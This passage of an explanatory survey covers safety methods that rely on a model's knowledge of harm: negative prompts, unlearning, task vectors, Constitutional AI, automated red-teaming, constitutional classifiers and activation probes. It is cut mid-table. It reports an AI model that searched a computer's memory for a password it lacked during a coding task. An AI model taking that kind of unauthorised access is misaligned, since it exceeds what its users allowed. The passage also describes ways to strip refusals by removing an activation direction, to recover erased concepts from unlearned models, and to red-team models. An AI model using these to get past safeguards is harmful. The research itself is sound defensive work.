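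Under the target formula, combining the two kinds of method can also add harm to the output. If the teacher's response to "nudity" is (0, 0.9) and η = 1, a perfect student's response is (0, −0.9). Suppose a user enters a different wording that still shifts the output by (1, 0.6), and the software uses "nudity" as a negative prompt with the same fixed weight as before. Subtracting 5 × (0, −0.9) adds 4.5 to the harm, and the result is (7.5, 9).

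Researchers have since used the frozen teacher with other kinds of generator. *GEM* (2026) adapts it to rectified-flow models, which follow a more direct path from noise to picture, and *Obliviate* (2026) adapts it to models that produce pictures one token at a time. *Obliviate* found the same trade-off between erasure and quality, though it was sharper in some models than in others. *FADE* (2026), which treats video, uses a teacher that an earlier stage has already partly erased, so training only has to deal with whatever signal is left. If the earlier stage had left no response to the concept, the target would equal the teacher's output and this part of the training would change nothing. *FADE* still relies on a teacher because the alternative, a collection of videos free of the concept, would be expensive to assemble and hard to define.

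*UnGuide* (2025) runs the original model and an edited copy together when generating pictures, and gives the edited copy more influence when a prompt contains the unwanted concept. This may protect the quality of other pictures, but the developer has to keep the original model, which can still produce the unwanted concept.

### The same subtraction in text

Language models can use the same arithmetic. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered a model away from toxic text with two helpers, an "expert" that they had fine-tuned on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" that they had fine-tuned on toxic ones. For each possible next token, a language model computes a score, which a function called softmax turns into a probability. If *z*, *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the scores from the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, the next token comes from

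softmax(*z* + α (*z*⁺ − *z*⁻)).

If the anti-expert gives a word four times the probability that the expert does, then with α = 2, the value they used, the word's weight falls to a sixteenth of what it was, relative to words to which the two give equal probability.

In the experiment, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continued each of 10,000 harmless opening phrases 25 times. The chance of at least one toxic continuation was 0.520. Adding both the expert and the anti-expert reduced it to 0.128. The anti-expert alone reduced it to 0.191, while replacing GPT-2 with the harmless expert reduced it only to 0.464. Information about what to avoid was thus much more useful than further training on harmless text. However, using the anti-expert without the expert made the text less fluent. In that version the scores become (1 + α) *z* − α *z*⁻, which has the same form as classifier-free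 guidance.

Here the source model is separate from the treated one and can be much weaker. Helpers made from the smallest GPT-2 worked about as well as large ones. The large helpers also reduced toxicity from 0.515 to 0.111 in a version of GPT-3 whose weights Liu and colleagues did not have. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes were enough to train a useful anti-expert. But producing toxic text is mostly a matter of disposition and takes little knowledge. A small model with no knowledge of virology would hardly help identify which sentences about viruses a large model should avoid.

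Developers can also do the subtraction once, on the weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a model to do the unwanted thing and recorded how each weight changed. If θ is the original list of weights and θ′ the list after fine-tuning, the difference τ = θ′ − θ is a *task vector*. They then moved the original weights the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − λτ,

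with λ chosen by testing. (Methods that add or subtract vectors in a model's activations, a later subject, leave the weights alone.)

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments, which raised the share of its outputs that were toxic from 4.8 to 57 per cent. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8 per cent, with little loss of fluency. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, which fits the argument that selective suppression requires information about the target. Fine-tuning on harmless comments instead lowered the share to 1.8 per cent, so a developer could get much of the benefit without training a toxic model.

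The toxic model is no longer needed after the subtraction, but while it exists, it is more toxic than the model the developer set out to fix. That hardly matters for rude comments, but using the same method to remove a model's biological weapons capability would begin with training a model to be good at it. The method may also need refinement to work on larger models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain subtraction could not reduce toxicity much in Llama-2-7B, a later model from Meta, without harming its other abilities. Part of the toxic task vector was shared with vectors for unrelated tasks, and subtracting only the unshared part worked better.

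Erasure of Language Memory applies the idea of the frozen teacher to dangerous knowledge. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, use a language model's own probabilities to classify text. If a passage becomes more likely after the words "As an expert in bioweapons", it counts as an expert's work. The method compares this expert introduction, *e*, with a novice introduction, *v*, and builds a target for each next token *x* after the text *h*:

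*P*_target(*x* | *h*) ∝ *P*(*x* | *h*) × [*P*(*x* | *v*, *h*) / *P*(*x* | *e*, *h*)]^η.

The method lowers the probability of tokens that an expert would be more likely to write and raises the probability of those a novice would write. The original model computes all three probabilities on a set of texts about the target. A copy then learns to match the adjusted probabilities, while extra training on other texts keeps the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

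Erasure lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions of WMDP from 64.4 to 29.7 per cent, where guessing scores 25 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 56.6 per cent. Llama3-70B fell from 82.4 to 32.1 per cent on the biology questions. The two largest models needed no extra training to keep their answers fluent, and Gandikota and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models classify text more precisely. If so, a model that knows more about a dangerous subject is more useful for guiding the erasure of that knowledge. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how precisely the models classified text.

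They also tried replacing the model's judgement with a random target, a rare direct test of how much the source model's knowledge contributes. The biology score then fell only to 57.9 per cent, so the knowledge mattered a lot. On the cybersecurity questions, however, the random target lowered the score to 28.7 per cent, close to the full method's 27.2 per cent. It also made the model's answers incoherent. For that subject, the chosen texts seem to have supplied enough information to lower the score, and the model's own knowledge mainly helped to keep its answers coherent.

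### Negative prompts on a model that has already unlearned

If negative guidance depends on the model's response to the unwanted concept, it should lose its effect once unlearning has weakened that response. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They first applied DUO, an unlearning method that trains a model on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures to favour the safe ones. They made four versions with different values of β, a setting that controls how closely the model is held to its original outputs. A lower β generally makes the model safer but changes its pictures more.

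They then added one of two safeguards to each version, Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE, both of which use a list of forbidden terms. SAFREE adjusts the representation of the user's prompt when it comes too close to the forbidden terms, rather than subtracting an output. The nudity test used 95 adversarial prompts, and the defence success rate was the share for which a detector found no nudity.

Finally, they replaced the forbidden terms with a representation of nudity recovered from the unlearned model. They generated pictures with the original Stable Diffusion and kept 77 that the detector had clearly flagged as nude. They then froze the unlearned model's weights and searched for the input vector *c* that best helped it estimate the noise added to those pictures. The search minimised the average of ‖ε − ε(*z*, *c*)‖², where ε is the added noise and ε(*z*, *c*) is the model's estimate of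 it, and took about 15 minutes per model. The resulting vector doesn't correspond to any ordinary word, but it can be used in place of one in a prompt.

| β | Unlearned model alone | Safe Latent Diffusion, usual terms | Safe Latent Diffusion, recovered concept | SAFREE, usual terms | SAFREE, recovered concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.897 | 0.947 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.989 |
| 500 | 0.926 | 0.937 | 0.979 | 0.842 | 0.968 |
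| 1000 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.989 | 0.684 | 0.958 |
| 2000 | 0.442 | 0.484 | 0.937 | 0.568 | 0.947 |

At β = 500, the unlearned model alone was safe on 88 of the 95 prompts. With the usual terms, Safe Latent Diffusion raised this to 89 and SAFREE lowered it to 80. Using the recovered concept instead raised the counts to 93 and 92, respectively. The recovered concept made a much larger difference at β = 1000, where Safe Latent Diffusion left the safety rate at 0.716 with the usual terms but raised it to 0.989 with the recovered concept.

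The recovered concept also changed the pictures more. At β = 500, similarity to the original model's pictures fell from 0.677 to 0.560 when Safe Latent Diffusion used it instead of the usual terms, so part of the gain may come from stronger interference. But interference can't explain all of the gain, because the β = 2000 model with Safe Latent Diffusion and the recovered concept was both slightly safer than the β = 500 model alone (0.937 against 0.926) and slightly closer to the original pictures (0.712 against 0.696).

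These results fit the two-component example. The usual terms no longer produce a useful vector like (0, 0.9), so there is little to subtract, but other prompts can still bring out the harm. The recovered vector makes the subtraction work again because the model can still represent nudity. DUO had therefore suppressed the capability rather than removed it, and the most effective safeguard relied on the capability that remained. Subtraction would also have nothing to remove in a model that truly could not draw nudity, but that model would not need the safeguard. The danger lies in a model that no longer responds to a concept's name but can still produce the concept.

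The violence test, with 150 prompts, gives some further support. With the lightest unlearning (β = 2000), adding Safe Latent Diffusion with the usual terms raised the success rate from 0.187 to 0.580. With the heaviest (β = 250), adding it lowered the rate from 0.607 to 0.560. This is consistent with unlearning gradually removing the response that the subtraction needs.

The nudity results at β = 2000 fit less well. Unlearning was light there too, yet the usual terms raised the rate only from 0.442 to 0.484. The adversarial prompts may have been too strong for Safe Latent Diffusion with or without unlearning. Shin and colleagues don't report how Safe Latent Diffusion performed on the original model with the same prompts, so their results can't separate the two explanations. The vanishing response also can't explain why SAFREE sometimes made matters worse, since a safeguard that has lost its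 signal should have no effect.

The study is a short workshop paper on one unlearning method and one image model, so it can't show how often such conflicts occur. Shin and colleagues recovered a single vector from each model, and that vector depended on pictures from the original, fully capable model. The same search might also find a usable vector in a model that had never learned to draw nudity, but they did not try it on one. Automatic detectors are another weakness, because Kil and colleagues found that they often score a picture as safe when the generator has broken down and produced meaningless noise.

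Guidance and data filtering also appear to work together. Schramowski and colleagues applied Safe Latent Diffusion to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, and got fewer inappropriate pictures than with either method alone. The filtering had missed some explicit pictures and had not changed the model's pretrained text encoder, so the model may still have responded to the forbidden words enough for the subtraction to work.

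## Models that criticise and test models

A language model that has learned what harmful text looks like can point out what is wrong with an answer, write questions that lead another model into bad answers, or write examples that teach a smaller model to spot harmful text. These methods use the source model mostly while developers build or test a system. They divide the work into separate steps, which makes it easier to see which steps require a model to produce harmful text and which only require it to recognise such text.

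### Constitutional AI

Developers commonly train a chatbot by asking people to compare pairs of its answers. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict which answer people would choose. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to write answers the preference model scores highly. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced the human judgements about harm with judgements by a model. They guided this model with a "constitution", a set of short principles in plain English.

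They began with a *helpful-only model*, which follows instructions but has had no training to refuse harmful ones. The first stage works as follows:

1. Give the helpful-only model a request designed to draw out harm. It usually complies.
2. Ask the same model to criticise its answer according to a principle picked at random from a list of 16.
3. Ask it to rewrite the answer to meet the criticism.
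4. Repeat the criticism and rewriting until there are four revisions.
5. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the requests paired with the revised answers. Mix in the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests, so that the new model stays useful.

In the second stage, a model's preferences replace human labels for harmlessness:

6. Have the model from step 5 write two answers to each harmful request.
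7. Show both answers to a feedback model, usually one that has had only pretraining, and ask which is less harmful according to a principle.
8. Train a preference model on these choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness.
9. Use reinforcement learning to train the model from step 5 towards answers that the preference model scores highly.

The feedback model answers a multiple-choice question with options A and B. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, the preference model learns to favour A with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

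The training used 182,831 harmful requests. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a pretrained model wrote the rest from examples. The preference model learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and no human comparisons of harmlessness. Crowdworkers who chatted with the finished models judged them less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. The new models also tended to explain their objections, whereas earlier ones gave canned refusals. With too much training, they began to scold users or add stock reassurances to their answers.

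### Which steps need harmful output

| Step | What the model must do | Ability it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer a harmful request | Production |
| 2 | Criticise the answer | Recognition, and putting the problem into words |
| 3–4 | Rewrite the answer | Recognition, and writing a harmless answer |
| 5 | Learn from the revised answers | Neither |
| 6 | Write two answers that differ in harmfulness | Some production |
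| 7 | Choose the less harmful answer | Recognition |
| 8–9 | Score answers during training | Recognition |

Only the first step clearly requires a model to produce harmful answers, and even that may take little knowledge. In Bai and colleagues' printed example, the harmful advice is made up, but the model still criticises and revises it. A model without knowledge of chemistry could probably supply a false recipe for a poison, and the revised answer would still teach the new model to decline. The first step therefore depends mostly on the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests. Subtle harm would be an exception. If a single technical detail makes an answer dangerous, the draft has to contain that detail and the critic needs enough knowledge to explain why it matters.

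Constitutional AI suppresses a capability rather than removing it, because it only trains a pretrained model to respond differently. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the Swiss AI Initiative used a similar method for its model Apertus, with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values.

### When the critic is weak

Bai and colleagues tested whether the written criticism matters by having models revise their answers without it. Small models wrote less harmful revisions if they criticised the draft first, but this made hardly any difference for large models. Their largest model, with 52 billion weights, often made inaccurate or exaggerated criticisms, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts.

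Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 42 per cent of the time, down from 71 per cent, while the model's score on a conversation test fell by 9.8 per cent. The finished model also sometimes repeated its closing pleasantries. Zhang traced this to the model's own revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis that the later training taught it to imitate.

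Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but the experiment included no larger model, and cleaning up the revisions might have prevented the fault. The model also did not improve entirely by itself, because GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI, chose between the answers in the second stage.

Models of similar size can differ greatly as critics. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) had four models with 7 to 9 billion weights criticise and revise their own answers, without any further training. They first suppressed each model's refusals by removing one direction from its activations, so that its initial answers would be harmful, and then gave it 90 harmful requests. Two models built on Llama 3.1 made their answers much less harmful. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice the harm, and some criticisms suggested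 improvements to a harmful answer.

After Chacón Menke and Phan suppressed Qwen2.5's refusals, it almost always answered no when asked whether a described action was wrong. Its accuracy on these questions fell from 73.7 per cent to 53.7 per cent, close to guessing. It could still recognise harm in multiple-choice questions about illegal activities, where its score fell from 89.8 per cent to 82.1 per cent. The operation on its activations may have caused the poor criticism, and they did not test how well the unaltered models criticised. Their results therefore can't show that Qwen2.5 was a weak critic to begin with.

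An outside judge can make up for a weak critic by filtering its revisions. In *Distilled Self-Critique of LLMs with Synthetic Data*, Gallego (2023) had a model criticise and revise its own answers, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to accept or reject each revision, and trained the model on the accepted ones. Stable Beluga 7B, a small chatbot, started with a safety score of 0.16 out of 1. Training on unfiltered revisions raised the score to 0.65, and training on accepted revisions raised it to 0.90. GPT-3.5 also gave the final scores, so some of the gain may reflect answers that suited this particular judge.

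In another of Gallego's experiments, a model had to write news stories without naming anyone. Stable Beluga criticised its own stories too poorly, so Gallego used Mistral 7B. Mistral's stories averaged 4.40 names. Self-criticism reduced this to 1.00, and training on accepted revisions reduced it to 0.35. Because the target was so simple, the outside signal could come from a judge that only finds names in text, a small model that could not have written the stories itself.

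A model can also write the principles. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave three sizes of Qwen3, a family of reasoning models, a few labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. Each model wrote a guideline for telling them apart, tried it on more examples and rewrote it four times in response to its mistakes. The model then scored all five versions and kept the best. GPT-4o, as an outside judge, agreed with the model's choice in five of six cases.

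The smallest model, with 4 billion weights, was better at applying a guideline than at writing one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues combined safety on harmful requests and helpfulness on harmless ones into a single score. On one set of requests, the small model scored 0.776 with its own guideline and 0.928 with one from the 8-billion-weight model. The 14-billion-weight model, though larger, wrote guidelines that worked less well than those from the 8-billion-weight one.

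### Correcting mistakes without outside help

Self-critique depends on a model being able to improve its first answer without new information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models often made their answers to reasoning problems worse by reviewing them. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after one round of review and to 89.0 per cent after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one round.

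Earlier studies had reported improvements because they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent on the mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) attributes the difficulty to finding mistakes, since models could correct a mistake when told where it was.

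Simple arithmetic may explain why imperfect criticism can reduce harm but spoil mathematics. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are good, *a* the share of good answers that revision spoils, and *b* the share of bad answers that it repairs. After revision, the share of good answers is

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*,

so revising helps only if (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pa*. GPT-4 started with *p* = 0.955. Even if it had repaired every wrong answer, spoiling 5 per cent of the right ones would have left it worse off.

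When a helpful-only model responds to harmful requests, most of its first drafts are harmful. Suppose only one draft in ten is harmless. A critic that repairs half of the harmful drafts and spoils a fifth of the harmless ones would raise the harmless share from 10 to 53 per cent. The inaccurate critics in Constitutional AI could still be useful because most of the drafts they criticised needed changing.

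*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly says that Constitutional AI works only when the revision scores better than the answer it replaces. It warns that otherwise a model may learn to repeat safety phrases without understanding them. Good criticism can also fail because the model doesn't use it. *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) found that models asked to correct morally objectionable answers tended to follow their own step-by-step reasoning even when outside feedback was more helpful.

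The figures from Huang and colleagues are for models from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how well current models check their work. More recent evidence on safety is more favourable, though it comes from small models. In Chacón Menke and Phan's experiment, a version of Llama trained to reason before answering reduced harm more consistently than the ordinary version. The Qwen3 models, which also reason first, were usually right about which of their guidelines was best.

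### Generating, judging and criticising

A model may detect that an answer is flawed without being able to say what the flaw is. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) devised a way to measure this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained models at OpenAI to summarise passages, judge whether a summary had flaws and describe a flaw. Each model learned all these tasks together, so any knowledge it used to write summaries should also have been available for criticising them.

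They compared the abilities by the quality of the summaries that each one leads to:

- *G*, for generating, is the average quality of a single summary.
- *D*, for judging (or discriminating), is the quality when the model writes two summaries and keeps the one it judges less likely to have flaws.
- *C*, for criticising, is the quality when the model criticises both summaries, a person rates how serious each criticism is, and the summary with the less serious one is kept.

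If *D* is higher than *G*, the model can distinguish its better summaries from its worse ones. If *D* is higher than *C*, the model seems to detect flaws that it doesn't state. The differences can't be very large, because even a perfect choice between two summaries beats a fresh one only 75 per cent of the time.

Both judging and criticising improved on plain generation, except on tasks that a model could not do at all. *D* was higher than *C* for summaries and for a logic puzzle in which the model had to choose true or false for each variable to satisfy a list of conditions. *C* was higher for adding six-digit numbers and answering reading-comprehension questions. The gap between *D* and *C* for summaries stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, so larger models' ability to explain what they noticed did not catch up with their ability to notice it.

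Unspoken knowledge about flaws may explain only part of the gap. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise the style of a human writer whose summaries often have flaws, and mark a summary down without finding anything wrong with it. The model's criticism still helped reviewers, who found 45 per cent of deliberately planted flaws with it and 27 per cent without it. Larger models could also use criticism to improve their own summaries, but small models gained nothing from revising.

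*Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B recognised 84 per cent of a set of disguised harmful requests when asked to judge them, but resisted only 8 per cent when asked to answer them. Instructing models to judge each request before answering raised the average defence rate to 99 per cent across several models and kinds of disguise. The models already had the information they needed to refuse but did not use it by default. In Chacón Menke and Phan's study, Qwen2.5 did well on multiple-choice questions but badly at open-ended criticism, which looks more like the gap between *D* and *C*.

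These gaps weaken the argument that suppression needs a capable model, because it assumes that a model that can recognise harmful work can also produce it. If a model is better at judging its work than at doing it, a good judge of some harmful task might be rather bad at carrying it out. But the judges in these studies could also do the tasks to some extent, so the results don't show that a model can judge a task it can't do at all.

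### Models that write tests

Self-critique starts with requests that already draw out harm, which someone has to find. Red-teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated it in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model wrote test questions, a target model answered them, and a classifier scored the answers for offensiveness. The test writer and the target were both based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, while the classifier had only 1.4 billion.

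Perez and colleagues first asked the test writer for a list of questions to ask someone, without telling it to provoke offensive replies. It wrote 500,000 different questions, and the target gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7 per cent. They then used these failures to improve the test writer. They showed it successful questions as examples, fine-tuned it on them, or used reinforcement learning to reward it for questions that led to offensive replies.

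Reinforcement learning raised the failure rate to more than 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the questions then contained the same word. A penalty for departing too far from the question-writing model's original behaviour helps keep the questions varied. Perez and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 0.3 in that run. With a weight of 0.4, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers.

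The test writer needed little ability to be offensive. Only 2.3 per cent of its first 500,000 questions were offensive, compared with 36 per cent of the human testers' questions. The classifier, which was 200 times smaller than the target, determined what counted as a failure. But testing whether a model gives working advice on nerve agents would require a test writer that can ask the right questions and a classifier that can tell correct advice from nonsense.

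A test writer can find only failures that it might think to look for. If it writes a certain kind of question with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent questions is of that kind is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With 500,000 questions, a kind of question that turns up once in a million has about a 39 per cent chance of appearing at all. Writing more questions raises that chance, but helps little if *q* is practically zero. Perez and colleagues accept that biases in the test writer limit what it covers, and that a biased classifier may miss failures even when the right question comes up. They recommend the method as a complement to manual testing.

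Developers can widen the coverage by adding human testers, who notice different things, as the contrast in offensive questions suggests. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published 38,961 attacks written by people. Bai and colleagues drew on this human testing for Constitutional AI and had a model write 140,335 more requests. Developers can also train the question-writing model with reinforcement learning, which can lead it to questions it would otherwise seldom write. Rewarding variety, or adding a penalty like the one Perez and colleagues used, keeps the model from settling on a single successful pattern.

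These replies make the limit much less severe for failures that someone can recognise. However, a search guided by a classifier gets no reward for failures the classifier doesn't detect, so it isn't steered towards them. Perez and colleagues also found that smaller models were effective at writing tests, which is relevant to whether weak models can test strong ones.

### Classifiers trained on model-written examples

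Developers can also use model-written requests and answers to train a separate classifier, which then guards a chatbot while people use it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this at Anthropic to prevent users from obtaining detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their constitution lists forbidden kinds of content, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals, and permitted kinds, such as explanations of school chemistry. They trained the classifiers as follows:

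1. A helpful-only model writes requests that cover both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each request.
3. Another model filters out any refusals.
4. Software creates variants of the examples, for instance by translating or paraphrasing them. The helpful-only model also writes new attempts to get around safeguards.
5. One classifier learns to judge requests and another to judge answers. The second gives a new score after every token, so it can stop an answer before it is complete.

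Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a first version, and estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of the 113 reported attacks got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers. But this version refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. A later version, focused on chemical weapons, had a much longer list of permitted content. It blocked 95 per cent of automated attacks, compared with 14 per cent without the classifiers. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 per cent.

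A model that refuses to write about weapons can't supply the harmful examples needed to train a classifier. It is less clear how much weapons knowledge the model needs. A classifier might learn to recognise weapons instructions from examples with wrong details, just as Constitutional AI could make use of made-up advice. But a classifier trained only on a novice's guesses might miss an expert's answer that uses unfamiliar terms and procedures. Sharma and colleagues showed that larger classifiers and more training data improve protection, but those experiments don't isolate the effect of weapons knowledge in the model that writes the examples.

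Grading the attacks depends more clearly on a model with the capability. Sharma and colleagues had helpful-only models answer each forbidden question, turned the main points of those answers into a checklist, and counted how many points an attacker obtained. The checklist would have been useless if the helpful-only models had known nothing about weapons. The finished classifiers run without a helpful-only model, but a developer who wants to grade future attacks the same way has a reason to keep one.

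*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that still learns from model-written examples but uses much less compute. Its main classifier judges each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. A check that needs less compute runs first and passes only suspicious exchanges to the main classifier.

In the final version, the first check is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations. If *h* is the list of activations, the probe computes

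probability of harm = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* contains one learned weight for each activation, *b* is a learned constant and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. This takes almost no extra computation, because the guarded model has to compute its activations anyway. In their experiments with the probe, Cunningham and colleagues trained it to match the judgements of a classifier made from Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's models. Using the labels from the model-written data directly worked about as well.

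The final version ran on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a full classifier on every exchange. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. No attack got the model to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

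In the older type of system, 695,000 attempts revealed 13 serious weaknesses. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about four, so finding only one in the newer type is encouraging but could partly be luck. The evidence is much stronger for the improvement in cost than for the improvement in security.

The probe can use only what the guarded model computes, whereas a separate classifier can guard a model that has no knowledge of weapons. An advantage of this dependence is that the guarded model's activations seem to contain information about harm that the separate classifiers missed. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone.

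## Directions for harm inside the network

The probe that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 relies on harmful exchanges producing a different pattern in the model's activations than harmless ones. Developers can use such patterns to change a model as well as monitor it. They usually describe a pattern as a *direction*, a list with one number for each activation, that tracks a concept such as toxicity.

### Finding a direction and using it

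Suppose a developer collects a few hundred harmful texts and a few hundred harmless ones, runs the model on each, and records the activations *h* at one layer. The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from the other:

*v* = (average *h* for harmful texts) − (average *h* for harmless texts).

Dividing *v* by its length gives a direction *d* of length 1. The weights of a linear probe trained to separate the two groups can also be used as the direction.

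Both ways need labelled examples and a model that already responds differently to the two groups. If the model doesn't, *v* is close to zero and the probe does no better than chance. The method therefore relies on a distinction the treated model has learned to make, even when people supply all the labels.

Once developers have a direction, they can use it in three ways:

- **Reading.** The number *h* · *d* measures how strongly the concept is present.
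- **Steering.** The software replaces *h* with *h* − α*d*, subtracting the same amount every time.
- **Projecting out.** The software replaces *h* with *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*, subtracting exactly as much as it reads.

Take a network with only two activations, currently (3, 2), and a harm direction of (0.6, 0.8). The reading is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. Projecting the direction out gives

(3, 2) − 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, −0.72),

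which has a reading of zero. Steering with α = 3.4 would give the same result here, but not on other inputs. The activations (4, −3) already have a reading of zero, so projection leaves them alone, while steering moves them to (1.96, −5.72). A fixed negative prompt has the same fault when it distorts harmless pictures.

### What removing a direction costs

Projection can also damage a useful feature. If the first activation in the example tracks whether a text is about medicine, removing the harm direction reduces that signal from 3 to 0.96. The two features are entangled because their directions are not at right angles.

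A slanted projection can avoid this damage by removing one direction and leaving the other untouched, but *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) calculates that it must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the example, ρ is 0.6 and the factor is 1.25. At ρ = 0.99 the factor is about 7, and if the directions lie on the same line, no linear edit can separate them.

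They then measured the damage in small networks that compress 16 features into 4 activations and then reconstruct the features. In 30 of these networks, two features, A and B, pointed in exactly opposite directions. Before any edit, a random input containing B produced a higher output for B than a random input without it 85 per cent of the time. Removing B's direction reduced this to 50 per cent, which is chance, but more than doubled the error on A.

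Training the output for B to stay near zero, with the rest of the representation fixed, did no harm to A but removed very little. After this training, inputs containing B gave the higher output only 50 per cent of the time, but the figure rose to 82 per cent when Samanta and colleagues restored a single constant used in computing B's output. In these networks, a developer could either damage a neighbouring feature or leave B recoverable. Large models have far more room to keep features apart, so the trade-off may be less severe in them.

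### Adding a direction instead of subtracting it

Changing the sign of α turns *h* − α*d* into *h* + α*d*, so a vector that makes a model less toxic can also make it more toxic. Researchers have found that refusal also depends on such a direction, and Chacón Menke and Phan used this to switch off refusals before they tested self-critique.

Strengthening a direction doesn't always produce more of the behaviour it tracks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes a coding session in which the model lacked a password it needed and searched the computer's memory for one. Anthropic's researchers replayed the session while weakening or strengthening a direction associated with unsafe and risky code. When they weakened it, the model carried on by ordinary means and never considered the search. When they strengthened it, the model also searched less, because it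 called the task unsafe and refused. In some other sessions, moderate strengthening made misbehaviour more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

Anthropic suggests that the direction carries both the content of a forbidden action and a negative connotation, and that a strong enough connotation can trigger refusal. If so, representing an action as harmful and refusing to do it are separate steps, though the first can lead to the second. The Qwen2.5 results in the previous section are consistent with this, since those models could often recognise harmful requests that they did not refuse. However, removing the refusal direction from one of them also damaged its judgement of whether an action was wrong, so the two steps are probably not fully independent.

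If a model has separate directions for harm and refusal, an attack that stops it from refusing may leave its representation of harm intact. A monitoring probe trained on examples of harm could then still flag the attack, while one trained on examples of refusal might miss it.

### Training on toxic text to make steering easier

Because steering needs a clear direction, a model that has seen more of the unwanted material might be easier to steer away from it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They began with a tiny network that had to represent 12 features with 4 activations, and measured how much each feature's direction overlapped with its nearest neighbour's. Features that were rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, but the overlap fell sharply as the network saw more examples of them, approaching the average for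 the other features.

They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on the same set of about 20 billion tokens of clean web pages. They added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, so that it made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the total. They trained a model on each mixture twice, from different random starting weights.

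To see how clearly the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained a probe on each of the network's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, using 8,960 short texts that people had labelled as toxic or not. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25 per cent toxic data than in the clean one (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). But that model had more heads with very accurate probes, and steering uses only those with the most accurate probes.

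Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at three strengths and had the models continue 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts. An automatic rater scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The loss in the table measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means more damage to its general ability.

| Training data | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
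|---|---|---|---|---|
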